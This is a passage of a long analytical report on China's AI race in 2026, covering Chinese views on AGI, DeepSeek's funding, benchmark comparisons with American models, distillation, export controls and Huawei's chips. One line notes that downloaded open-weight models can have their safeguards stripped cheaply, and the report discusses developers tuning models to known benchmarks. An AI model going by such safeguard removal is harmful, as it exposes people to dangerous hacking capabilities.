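Qian warns against judging Chinese companies by whether they use American terms. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute built a system that records how AI agents use tools and uses the records for training. The institute said the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither organisation called its work recursive self-improvement.

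The warning is fair, and it applies to any attempt to infer China's aims from official phrases. But the two examples are not equally strong. A company can have AI write most of its code while people still decide what to build and which experiments to run. A system that finds new network designs by itself is closer to doing research, though its value depends on whether any of those designs beat the existing ones.

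Other prominent figures in Chinese AI are less convinced that AGI is near. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said in 2024 that it was more than ten years away, but that was before reasoning models and capable agents appeared, and his view may have changed since. Ya-Qin Zhang, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, does not dispute the goal but has suggested it will take 15 to 20 years, because he thinks AI will have to master the physical world and then biology.

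Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, and Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, question whether AGI should be the priority. According to Qian, Gong thinks getting AI to everyone matters more for China than chasing AGI. Ren thinks China should use AI on practical problems and leave the philosophical questions to the Americans. His opinion carries some weight because Huawei makes the chips that Chinese developers increasingly depend on.

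### The route through robots

Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come through embodied AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng's version starts with a "brain" that understands language and images. Developers then give it a body and a world model that predicts what an action will do. The system repeatedly acts, compares the result with its prediction, and learns from the difference.

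The argument for this route is that robots can gather data missing from text, which contains only what people have written down, and from simulations, which contain only what their programmers put in. A robot that crushes an egg learns something about eggs and its own grip that it might never find in a book. Wu similarly argues that a model trained on a fixed collection of human writing will eventually run out of things to learn, so it needs new experience from the world to keep improving itself. Zhang Bo, a pioneer of Chinese robotics research at Tsinghua, describes three stages in which AI interacts first with people through language, then with the virtual world through agents, and finally with the physical world through robots.

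Local governments have paid for camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, sometimes with people controlling them remotely, to collect this kind of data. Alibaba and Ant Group have both released models intended for general-purpose robot control.

Qian thinks the theory is partly a product of China's circumstances. China has few advanced chips and many factories, so its researchers have good reason to favour a theory in which factories matter more. American labs have plenty of chips, and many of their researchers believe that AGI will come from software. Each theory suits the people who hold it, but that does not show that either is wrong.

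Liang disagrees with many of his compatriots here. He puts robots last because he expects self-improving AI to solve robotics, and he thinks starting with them would be slow and exhausting. DeepSeek had earlier treated multimodal AI as one of three bets on AGI, but by May 2026 he was calling it a component of products rather than part of the main path to AGI. So DeepSeek, the Chinese company most openly committed to AGI, has chosen roughly the same route as the American labs.

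The route to AGI affects the race argument. If AGI needs years of physical experience, nobody will reach it quickly through software alone, and pausing American model training for a few months would matter less. If Liang is right, the contest depends on research and chips.

The embodied view has also reached China's leaders. Qian reports that Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. The 15th Five-Year Plan does mention 通用人工智能, though not in the passage Yang quoted. It encourages work on multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and calls for exploring paths to 通用人工智能. The next sentence mentions general-purpose large models (通用大模型) separately, so Qian reasonably takes 通用人工智能 to mean AGI.

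This is better evidence of official interest in AGI than the 2017 plan, and it means nobody can argue that the new plan ignores AGI. The commitment is still modest, because the planners wrote "explore", set no date, and left AGI out of the executive summary. Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not convinced.

### Who pays for it

DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised about 50 billion yuan, or $7 billion. Liang put in roughly 20 billion yuan of his own money, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). The other 15 billion or so came from investors including JD.com, NetEase and the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, so the state was a minor investor in this round.

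It became more important in the second, which went ahead in October after the pause. DeepSeek has not published the total, but reports put it at about 105.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Company records support that figure, showing that the new investors' joint vehicle owns 17.3% of a company valued at about 615.5 billion yuan, a stake worth about 106 billion.

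Tencent and funds backed by CATL were again the largest contributors, with about 9.6% of the round each. State-owned China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, a state-backed brokerage, each provided about 7.7%, or some 8 billion yuan. China Telecom, also state-owned, invested as well. By then Liang's remarks about AGI had been circulating widely on the Chinese internet for months, so these investors knew what he wanted to do with the money.

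In May Liang had told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk takes this as reassurance that he would manage the company's finances carefully, not as a literal description of its relations with the party. State investors have since bought shares in DeepSeek, which is different from giving it a grant or taking charge of its research. A government running a central AGI project would have started by merging the companies building the same kind of model, but Liang complained that China had far too many of them and expected the market to reduce them to three or four.

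In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu later said it would spend more. A month earlier, the state-owned Bank of China had promised at least 1 trillion yuan over five years in loans and other finance for the whole AI industry, from data centres to companies that use AI in robotics. Borrowers have to repay the loans, and many have no interest in AGI.

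One of DeepSeek's investors suggested at the May meeting that the world's AI leaders might each be investing about $100 billion. That was too low for the biggest American companies. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The table converts the Chinese sums at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar and divides multi-year plans evenly across their years.

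| Source of money | Announced or reported sum | Per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's two rounds | About 155 billion yuan | $23 billion, raised in 2026 | One AI developer, probably over several years |
| Alibaba | At least 380 billion yuan over three years | $19 billion | Cloud and AI infrastructure |
| Bank of China | At least 1 trillion yuan over five years | $30 billion | Loans and other finance across the AI industry |
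| Amazon | About $220 billion in 2026 | $220 billion | All capital spending, including warehouses |

Alibaba and Amazon are the fairest comparison because both build data centres for their own AI and for cloud customers. Amazon plans to spend nearly 12 times as much in 2026 as Alibaba plans to spend per year on average. If Alibaba doubled its planned spending, Amazon would still spend about six times as much. Some of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses, but that can't explain most of the difference.

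So Chinese companies' budgets are too small for their stated goals if AGI requires the American method of training ever larger models. Wu's superintelligence roadmap looks especially underfunded. DeepSeek's second round gives it about three times the amount that Liang said was too little to train a model of the largest size, but the company also has to pay for research and for running its models.

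DeepSeek's use of its resources fits its goal much better. Liang said that about half of its core researchers were labelling data, the slow work of preparing good examples for training. He added that the search for continual learning needs few chips because at this stage it needs ideas. A small company could therefore make the discovery he hopes for, but exploiting it would take a great deal of computing power. If DeepSeek published the resulting model, as Liang intends, American labs could study it and apply what they learned with many more chips.

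### Why one DeepSeek researcher keeps going

On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post about working on AI that he thought would soon do his job. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips carry out a model's calculations quickly. He expected AI to match or beat him at this within six months to a year, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026).

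Liu loves the work and mourns losing it. He continues because he thinks that even if he slacked off or sabotaged DeepSeek's training, other companies' models would end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote.

Liu said he also joined DeepSeek, and stayed, because it publishes its models. He fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves and everyone else has only weak versions. He doesn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share the best AI, and compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

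Liu is making the American race argument with the countries reversed. He thinks AI may do great harm, expects his rivals to build it anyway, and would rather his own side built it first. Readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him, and several large news sites covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor made him take it down. Zhang thinks the reaction reflects a wider change of mood among Chinese AI researchers. They used to think that they and their American counterparts shared the same hopes for technology, but many now believe that hostility to China drives the American labs.

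Liu is giving his own view, and an American slowdown would affect his two reasons differently. The first would be somewhat weaker, though by "other companies" he could just as well mean Alibaba or Moonshot. The second might still hold during a pause, because an American lab that stopped training new models would keep control of the ones it had.

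## How close are Chinese models to the best American ones?

Most independent estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones. The lag is smallest in coding and larger in science and hacking. These estimates cover only released models, and American labs sometimes hold back their strongest ones, so the real lag is probably longer.

### V3, R1 and the $5.6 million figure

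DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of its network consists of small sub-networks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The amount of computation needed for training depends mainly on the number in use, so DeepSeek got much of the capacity of a huge model with the training computation of a mid-sized one.

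R1 added reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek gave the model maths and programming problems with answers that a computer could check. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and training made it more likely to produce text like the successful attempts and less likely to produce text like the failed ones. DeepSeek trained a trial version, R1-Zero, without any human examples of reasoning. Its score on a hard American school maths contest still rose from about 16% to 71%, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

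The famous cost figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. Training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The chip-hours reported for DeepSeek's V3 look right. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported chip-hours, each chip would have had to do about 330 trillion operations a second, which is well within an H800's capacity.

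But the $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, as DeepSeek stated in the report. It leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries, and the price of owning the hardware. It also excludes R1's reinforcement learning, which came later. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for the V3 run. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost about $61 million to buy, or eleven times the reported sum. Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American labs.

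Computing power is a fairer comparison, and V3 still does very well on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with about 100 times as much compute as V3 used. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one scale, Grok 3 scored 138.7, an updated V3 scored 136.5 and R1 scored 139.3. The margins of error overlap, so R1 and Grok 3 were about equal.

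### What investors and politicians made of R1

R1 briefly sank American stock markets, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its value on 27 January 2025. Investors reasoned that if good models were cheap to train, AI companies would need fewer chips. They were right that DeepSeek was efficient, but demand for chips suffered little, as the 2026 spending plans of Amazon and its rivals show. A lab that gets more out of each chip can use the same number to train a better model, so it still has reason to buy more.

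People in Washington took R1 as evidence that the American lead was disappearing, a reasonable fear given the numbers available at the time. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, puts the gap on Epoch's index at roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025. Extending that trend would have put China in the lead by about March 2025.

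In Epoch AI's data, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew to about 9 points by November 2025, as the best Chinese scores stopped rising. A Qwen model from Alibaba reached 145.3 in July, and three later Chinese models scored within a point of it: another Qwen model in September, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek's V3.2 in December. Over the same months, the best American score rose from 150 (OpenAI's GPT-5) to 154 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro).

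R1 had also looked closer to the frontier than it was. OpenAI had announced a much stronger model, o3, a month before R1 came out, but didn't release it until April.

### The Chinese models of late 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 to a more muted reaction. The Council on Foreign Relations judged it probably the best open model available but saw no sign in it that Chinese companies were closing the gap. Moonshot then took the lead among Chinese companies with Kimi K3 in July, followed by an improved version, K3.1 Pro, in October. Zhipu also released GLM-5.3 that summer.

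All of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. According to *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, 2026), K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, the final version of V4 Pro uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, and GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of 743 billion.

They are also more useful than R1 was. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

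Moonshot published a comparison of K3.1 Pro with two American models from September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are some of the scores, as reported by Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long coding projects (SWE-Marathon) | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
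| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| Financial documents (OfficeQA Pro v2) | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science 0.1) | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |

Moonshot took some of these scores from other people's tests, run under different conditions, so small differences mean little. The gap in scientific computing is far too large to dismiss for that reason. Independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis show a similar split. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, the score on Terminal-Bench rose from 13% to 67%, while the score on a set of physics research problems rose only from 23% to 25%. One would expect this pattern if Moonshot had put most of its extra training into coding and tool use. The science scores may matter more for the race to AGI, since a country that wants to lead has to do original research.

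K3.1 Pro's near-parity didn't last. When it came out, Artificial Analysis expected it to narrow the gap between the best open-weight and closed models to 3 points on its Intelligence Index, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). By early December the gap was 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Some of the change may come from the index, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions and Kimi's own score fell from 55 to about 47. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime.

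### Measuring the lag in months

The simplest way to measure the gap is to find the first American model that reached a Chinese model's score and count the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, using a different Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. R1 was 130 days behind at release, counting from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind.

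Raschka counts from the day a developer publishes the weights. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days by then, so the lag between products was closer to 52 days. But the lag grows every day until the next Chinese release, and by 3 December it was 93 days.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a more elaborate method, which it borrowed from the statistics of school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

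p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to all the results, on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

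This method works well for tests of different difficulty, but it reduces each model's ability to a single number. V4 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in maths and far behind in hacking, so its overall score depends on CAISI's decision to weight five fields equally.

Hacking is the most tested ability because it is dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025. On a separate index, GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

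| Source | Models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | General | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
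| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

The best-known figure is the 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global covered in *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). A small percentage gap can correspond to a long lag in time, particularly when both models are close to the top of the scale. CAISI's evaluation put V4 eight months behind overall, even though V4 scored only 3 points below GPT-5.5 on one of the maths contests.

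The lag in months seems to have shrunk in 2026, but the gap in ability has shrunk much less. Epoch AI found that the frontier gained about 14 points a year on its index up to late 2025, so a gap of 8 points would have meant a lag of about seven months. In 2026 the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models was again 8 points, but the lag was only four months. These figures are for open-weight models, the best of which have mostly been Chinese. The most likely explanation is that the best American models began improving faster and Chinese models did too, so the gap in ability stayed about the same.

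The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, at length. He shares the popular view that China is behind "but not by years" and thinks that if American labs reached superintelligence, Chinese labs could probably follow closely. His first claim fits the measurements, but the second assumes that a gap of a few months will always be small. If AI began to speed up its own development, the leader could gain far more in four months than it does now.

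### Why the real gap is probably larger

American labs don't release everything they build. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. These comparisons therefore mostly reflect when American companies chose to sell a model, which may be months after they had one that good. Chinese companies could be holding models back too, but they have less reason to, since they are behind and trying to win customers. Most of the estimates Liang gave DeepSeek's investors in May put the lag at a year or more.

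Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, and V4 shows how much this might matter. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own data showed V4 to be about as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on. On one, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the other, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. DeepSeek made a more modest claim in its technical paper, where it put V4 three to six months behind the frontier.

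Such a pattern could also arise without cheating, because all developers work hardest on the abilities they can measure, and they all measure performance on the famous benchmarks.

Zhou reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on one test of finding software vulnerabilities, the best result in the world, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhou takes results like this as evidence that the gap with American models keeps narrowing. But Barry puts the gap at 6 to 7 months for the same model on a broader index.

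In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their evidence was that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. A five-month gap does not mean the American lead has collapsed. The committees have a better case for worrying about what Chinese models can do, because anyone can now download one with abilities that Anthropic had refused to release, and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

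K3 did much worse in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In one of ten attempts, K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results measure what those models can do rather than what customers can get from them.

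### How a follower catches up

A lab that follows others saves the most by avoiding failed experiments. OpenAI didn't publish its method when it released its first reasoning models, but every other lab then knew that training models to reason worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model 130 days later and published both the method and the weights.

Chinese labs learn from each other in the same way. Moonshot built Kimi K2 in 2025 on an architecture close to V3's, so it didn't have to repeat DeepSeek's search for a good one. Researchers also carry unwritten knowledge with them. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

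But copying open work can't be the whole explanation, because American companies can copy it too. Amazon, which has a vast budget, released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, it was 175 days behind the closed frontier and about three months behind Moonshot. Amazon had access to everything Moonshot has published, though it may not have tried as hard.

### The evidence on distillation

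The most disputed shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but American labs object to rivals doing it secretly through fake accounts and relay services that hide who is using the model.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations, which SCSP has collected. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts in total. These counts are Anthropic's own and cover different periods. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns.

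If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, Alibaba's would total 144 billion tokens, about 1% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3, and DeepSeek's would total about 0.005% of it. That is too little for distillation to replace the main stage of training, but later stages need much less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so a few million good ones from Claude could noticeably improve a model's coding or tool use.

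The two House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". SCSP is more careful, accepting that Chinese engineers have made real gains but noting that benchmark scores can't separate those gains from the effects of distillation. Brookings thinks distillation is probably only part of the explanation. Anthropic's numbers give some support to that view, because Moonshot had about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba and went on to build the best Chinese model.

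According to 佘, Moonshot has replied that K3 improved mainly through original changes to its architecture, not by copying existing models. This doesn't rule out copying, because a company can design a better architecture and still train the model partly on Claude's answers.

The autumn of 2026 was a rough test of the claim that Chinese models depend on distillation. American labs had tightened their defences against it, and for more than two months after K3, Chinese companies released mostly small, fast models that attracted little notice. Many people in China and abroad concluded that the Americans had cut off the method Chinese labs had used to catch up. Then K3.1 Pro came out, and 佘 considers it the clearest counterexample to the claim.

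K3.1 Pro is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it is K3 with further training. Moonshot had already built K3 and could have collected data before the defences were in place. A new Chinese flagship trained from scratch after the summer would be stronger evidence.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might also explain K3's weakness at hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so there would be few good answers to copy.

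### What Chinese labs have invented

Chinese labs have developed new techniques as well as repeating what others had done. DeepSeek gave V3 an unusually large number of small experts and a way of compressing the model's working memory. For R1, it used a version of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the others in its batch, so a second large model isn't needed to judge them. Researchers around the world now use this method.

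For V3.2, DeepSeek developed a form of sparse attention, in which the model looks back at only the most relevant parts of a long text. Alibaba and Moonshot have worked on quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. According to Brookings, Moonshot built quantization into training and produced a fast reasoning model that stores each number in 4 bits. For K3, Moonshot lists a new training algorithm, a form of attention that takes less computation, a new way of passing information between layers, and a new design for the experts.

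Nearly all of these inventions get the same ability out of fewer chips or less memory, as one would expect from companies short of both. They show that Chinese researchers can do original work. They are weaker evidence that China could advance the frontier alone, since no Chinese lab has yet been first to a major new ability, as OpenAI was with reasoning models. K3.1 Pro's lead on long coding projects comes closest, but American models could already do that kind of work.

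Brookings notes that American AI leaders have acknowledged that the Chinese innovations are genuine. American labs now publish so little about how they build their best models that outsiders can't tell how many of those innovations the labs have adopted.

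## How much do chip shortages and export controls hold China back?

A shortage of advanced chips is China's biggest handicap in AI. Since 2022 China has acquired about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and the United States nearly three-quarters. American export controls cause much of the shortage, but in 2026 China also kept out chips that the United States was willing to sell. Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, though the gap in computing power alone would suggest about two years.

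### What developers need chips for

Training is the best-known use of AI chips, and larger models take more computation to train. According to 凤凰网科技, Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that the largest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time. He was guessing, because American labs don't publish this number. DeepSeek's own V4 Pro uses 49 billion, so a model of the size he described would take about 16 times as much computation to train on the same text.

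Researchers also need chips to test ideas on small models before a big training run, and most ideas fail. A lab with more chips can test more ideas at once, on models closer in size to the final one. A lab that follows others' work can skip many of these experiments, so a shortage would hurt China more if it had to make the next advance itself.

Serving users also takes chips, especially now that agents work on a task for hours. A company short of chips has to choose between serving customers and doing research. Liang thought DeepSeek's annual revenue could reach several hundred million dollars if demand kept growing and the company could buy more chips.

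### From the first controls to the H20

The United States announced its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026), the historian Chris Miller traces them to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The H800 matched Nvidia's best chip, the H100, at arithmetic but had slower connections. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, dropped the connection-speed test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which made it illegal to sell the H800 to China.

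Since then the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The main limit in the 2023 export controls was a performance score of 4,800. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400. It has fast memory, so it is much better at running AI models for users than at training them.

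In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and extended controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license chip sales almost everywhere in the world. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it.

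The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### Two governments limit the H200

In December 2025 Trump agreed to license sales of the H200 to China. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic speed, which is more than six times the H20's. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts" and said the United States was handing away its advantage.

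The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials now review licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 case by case, where before they refused them by default. The seller has to show that American customers won't wait longer for their chips, and that total shipments of the chip to China will be at most half its shipments to American customers. An American laboratory has to test samples, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The US government also takes 25% of the price, according to Brookings.

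The new policy applied only to chips going to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. If ByteDance wanted the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, the presumption of refusal still applied.

Very few H200s have reached China. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

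Washington had licensed many more, reportedly up to 100,000 chips per company, but Beijing was approving imports case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which is part of China under American export rules. But Hong Kong doesn't have enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts.

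Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027 and assumed that none would come from selling data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

So Beijing's limit was tighter than Washington's in the summer of 2026, at least for these two companies and this chip. The gap was large enough to matter for AGI. Liang had estimated that training one of the largest models would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips. That is roughly equal to 100,000 H200s, about as many as the US would have allowed a single company to buy.

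### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published in May 2026, estimates that American companies sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (each with the computing power of one H100) from 2022 to the end of 2025, and that about 9 million of them were available to rent. Chinese companies could have rented at most that many, and probably rented far fewer, since they had to compete with customers from the rest of the world.

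American officials tried to close this route in stages. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. This requirement did not cover chips owned by, say, a Malaysian company with Chinese customers.

A rule that took effect on 19 November covers those. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. That threshold is lower than it sounds:

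12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

Renting a cluster like the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3 would now require a licence. The licensing threshold applies to linked data centres combined, so a company can't avoid it by spreading its rental over several sites in one network. Operators that already have large Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days, or by mid-February 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

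The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the bureau wanted to treat remote access more like physical shipments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new label for ordinary AI technology. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reports that its chair, John Moolenaar, said China had exploited the remote-access loophole for years.

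The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The Commerce Department thinks chips are especially likely to leak from these countries to others, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The largest suspected leak involves Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia. Some of the chips may have gone to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the case to find out whether officials mishandled it. At $40,000 a chip, including a share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. If even a tenth reached China, they would outnumber the legal H200 deliveries reported by August. Nobody outside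 the investigation knows how many did, and smuggled chips are the least certain part of any estimate of China's supply.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Its Ascend 950PR went into mass production in March 2026, and orders suggested that Huawei's AI chip revenue could reach $12 billion for the year, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about $12 billion every ten days.

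Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950 chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It also estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4% as much computing power as those Nvidia makes. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, even if Huawei keeps to its published plans.

Liang was more optimistic about quality. He put Huawei only two years behind and said four of its chips could do the work of one Nvidia chip. The two estimates mostly agree about the chips themselves. Nvidia's GB300 is a bit more than twice as fast as an H100, so by Epoch AI's figures it would equal between four and five Ascend 950s. Liang gets a shorter lag because he compares complete systems, in which Huawei makes up for weaker chips by wiring more of them together. He admitted that Huawei's chips would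 age badly. He would write off an Nvidia chip over five years but a Huawei chip over three at most, because after that it would use too much electricity for the work it does.

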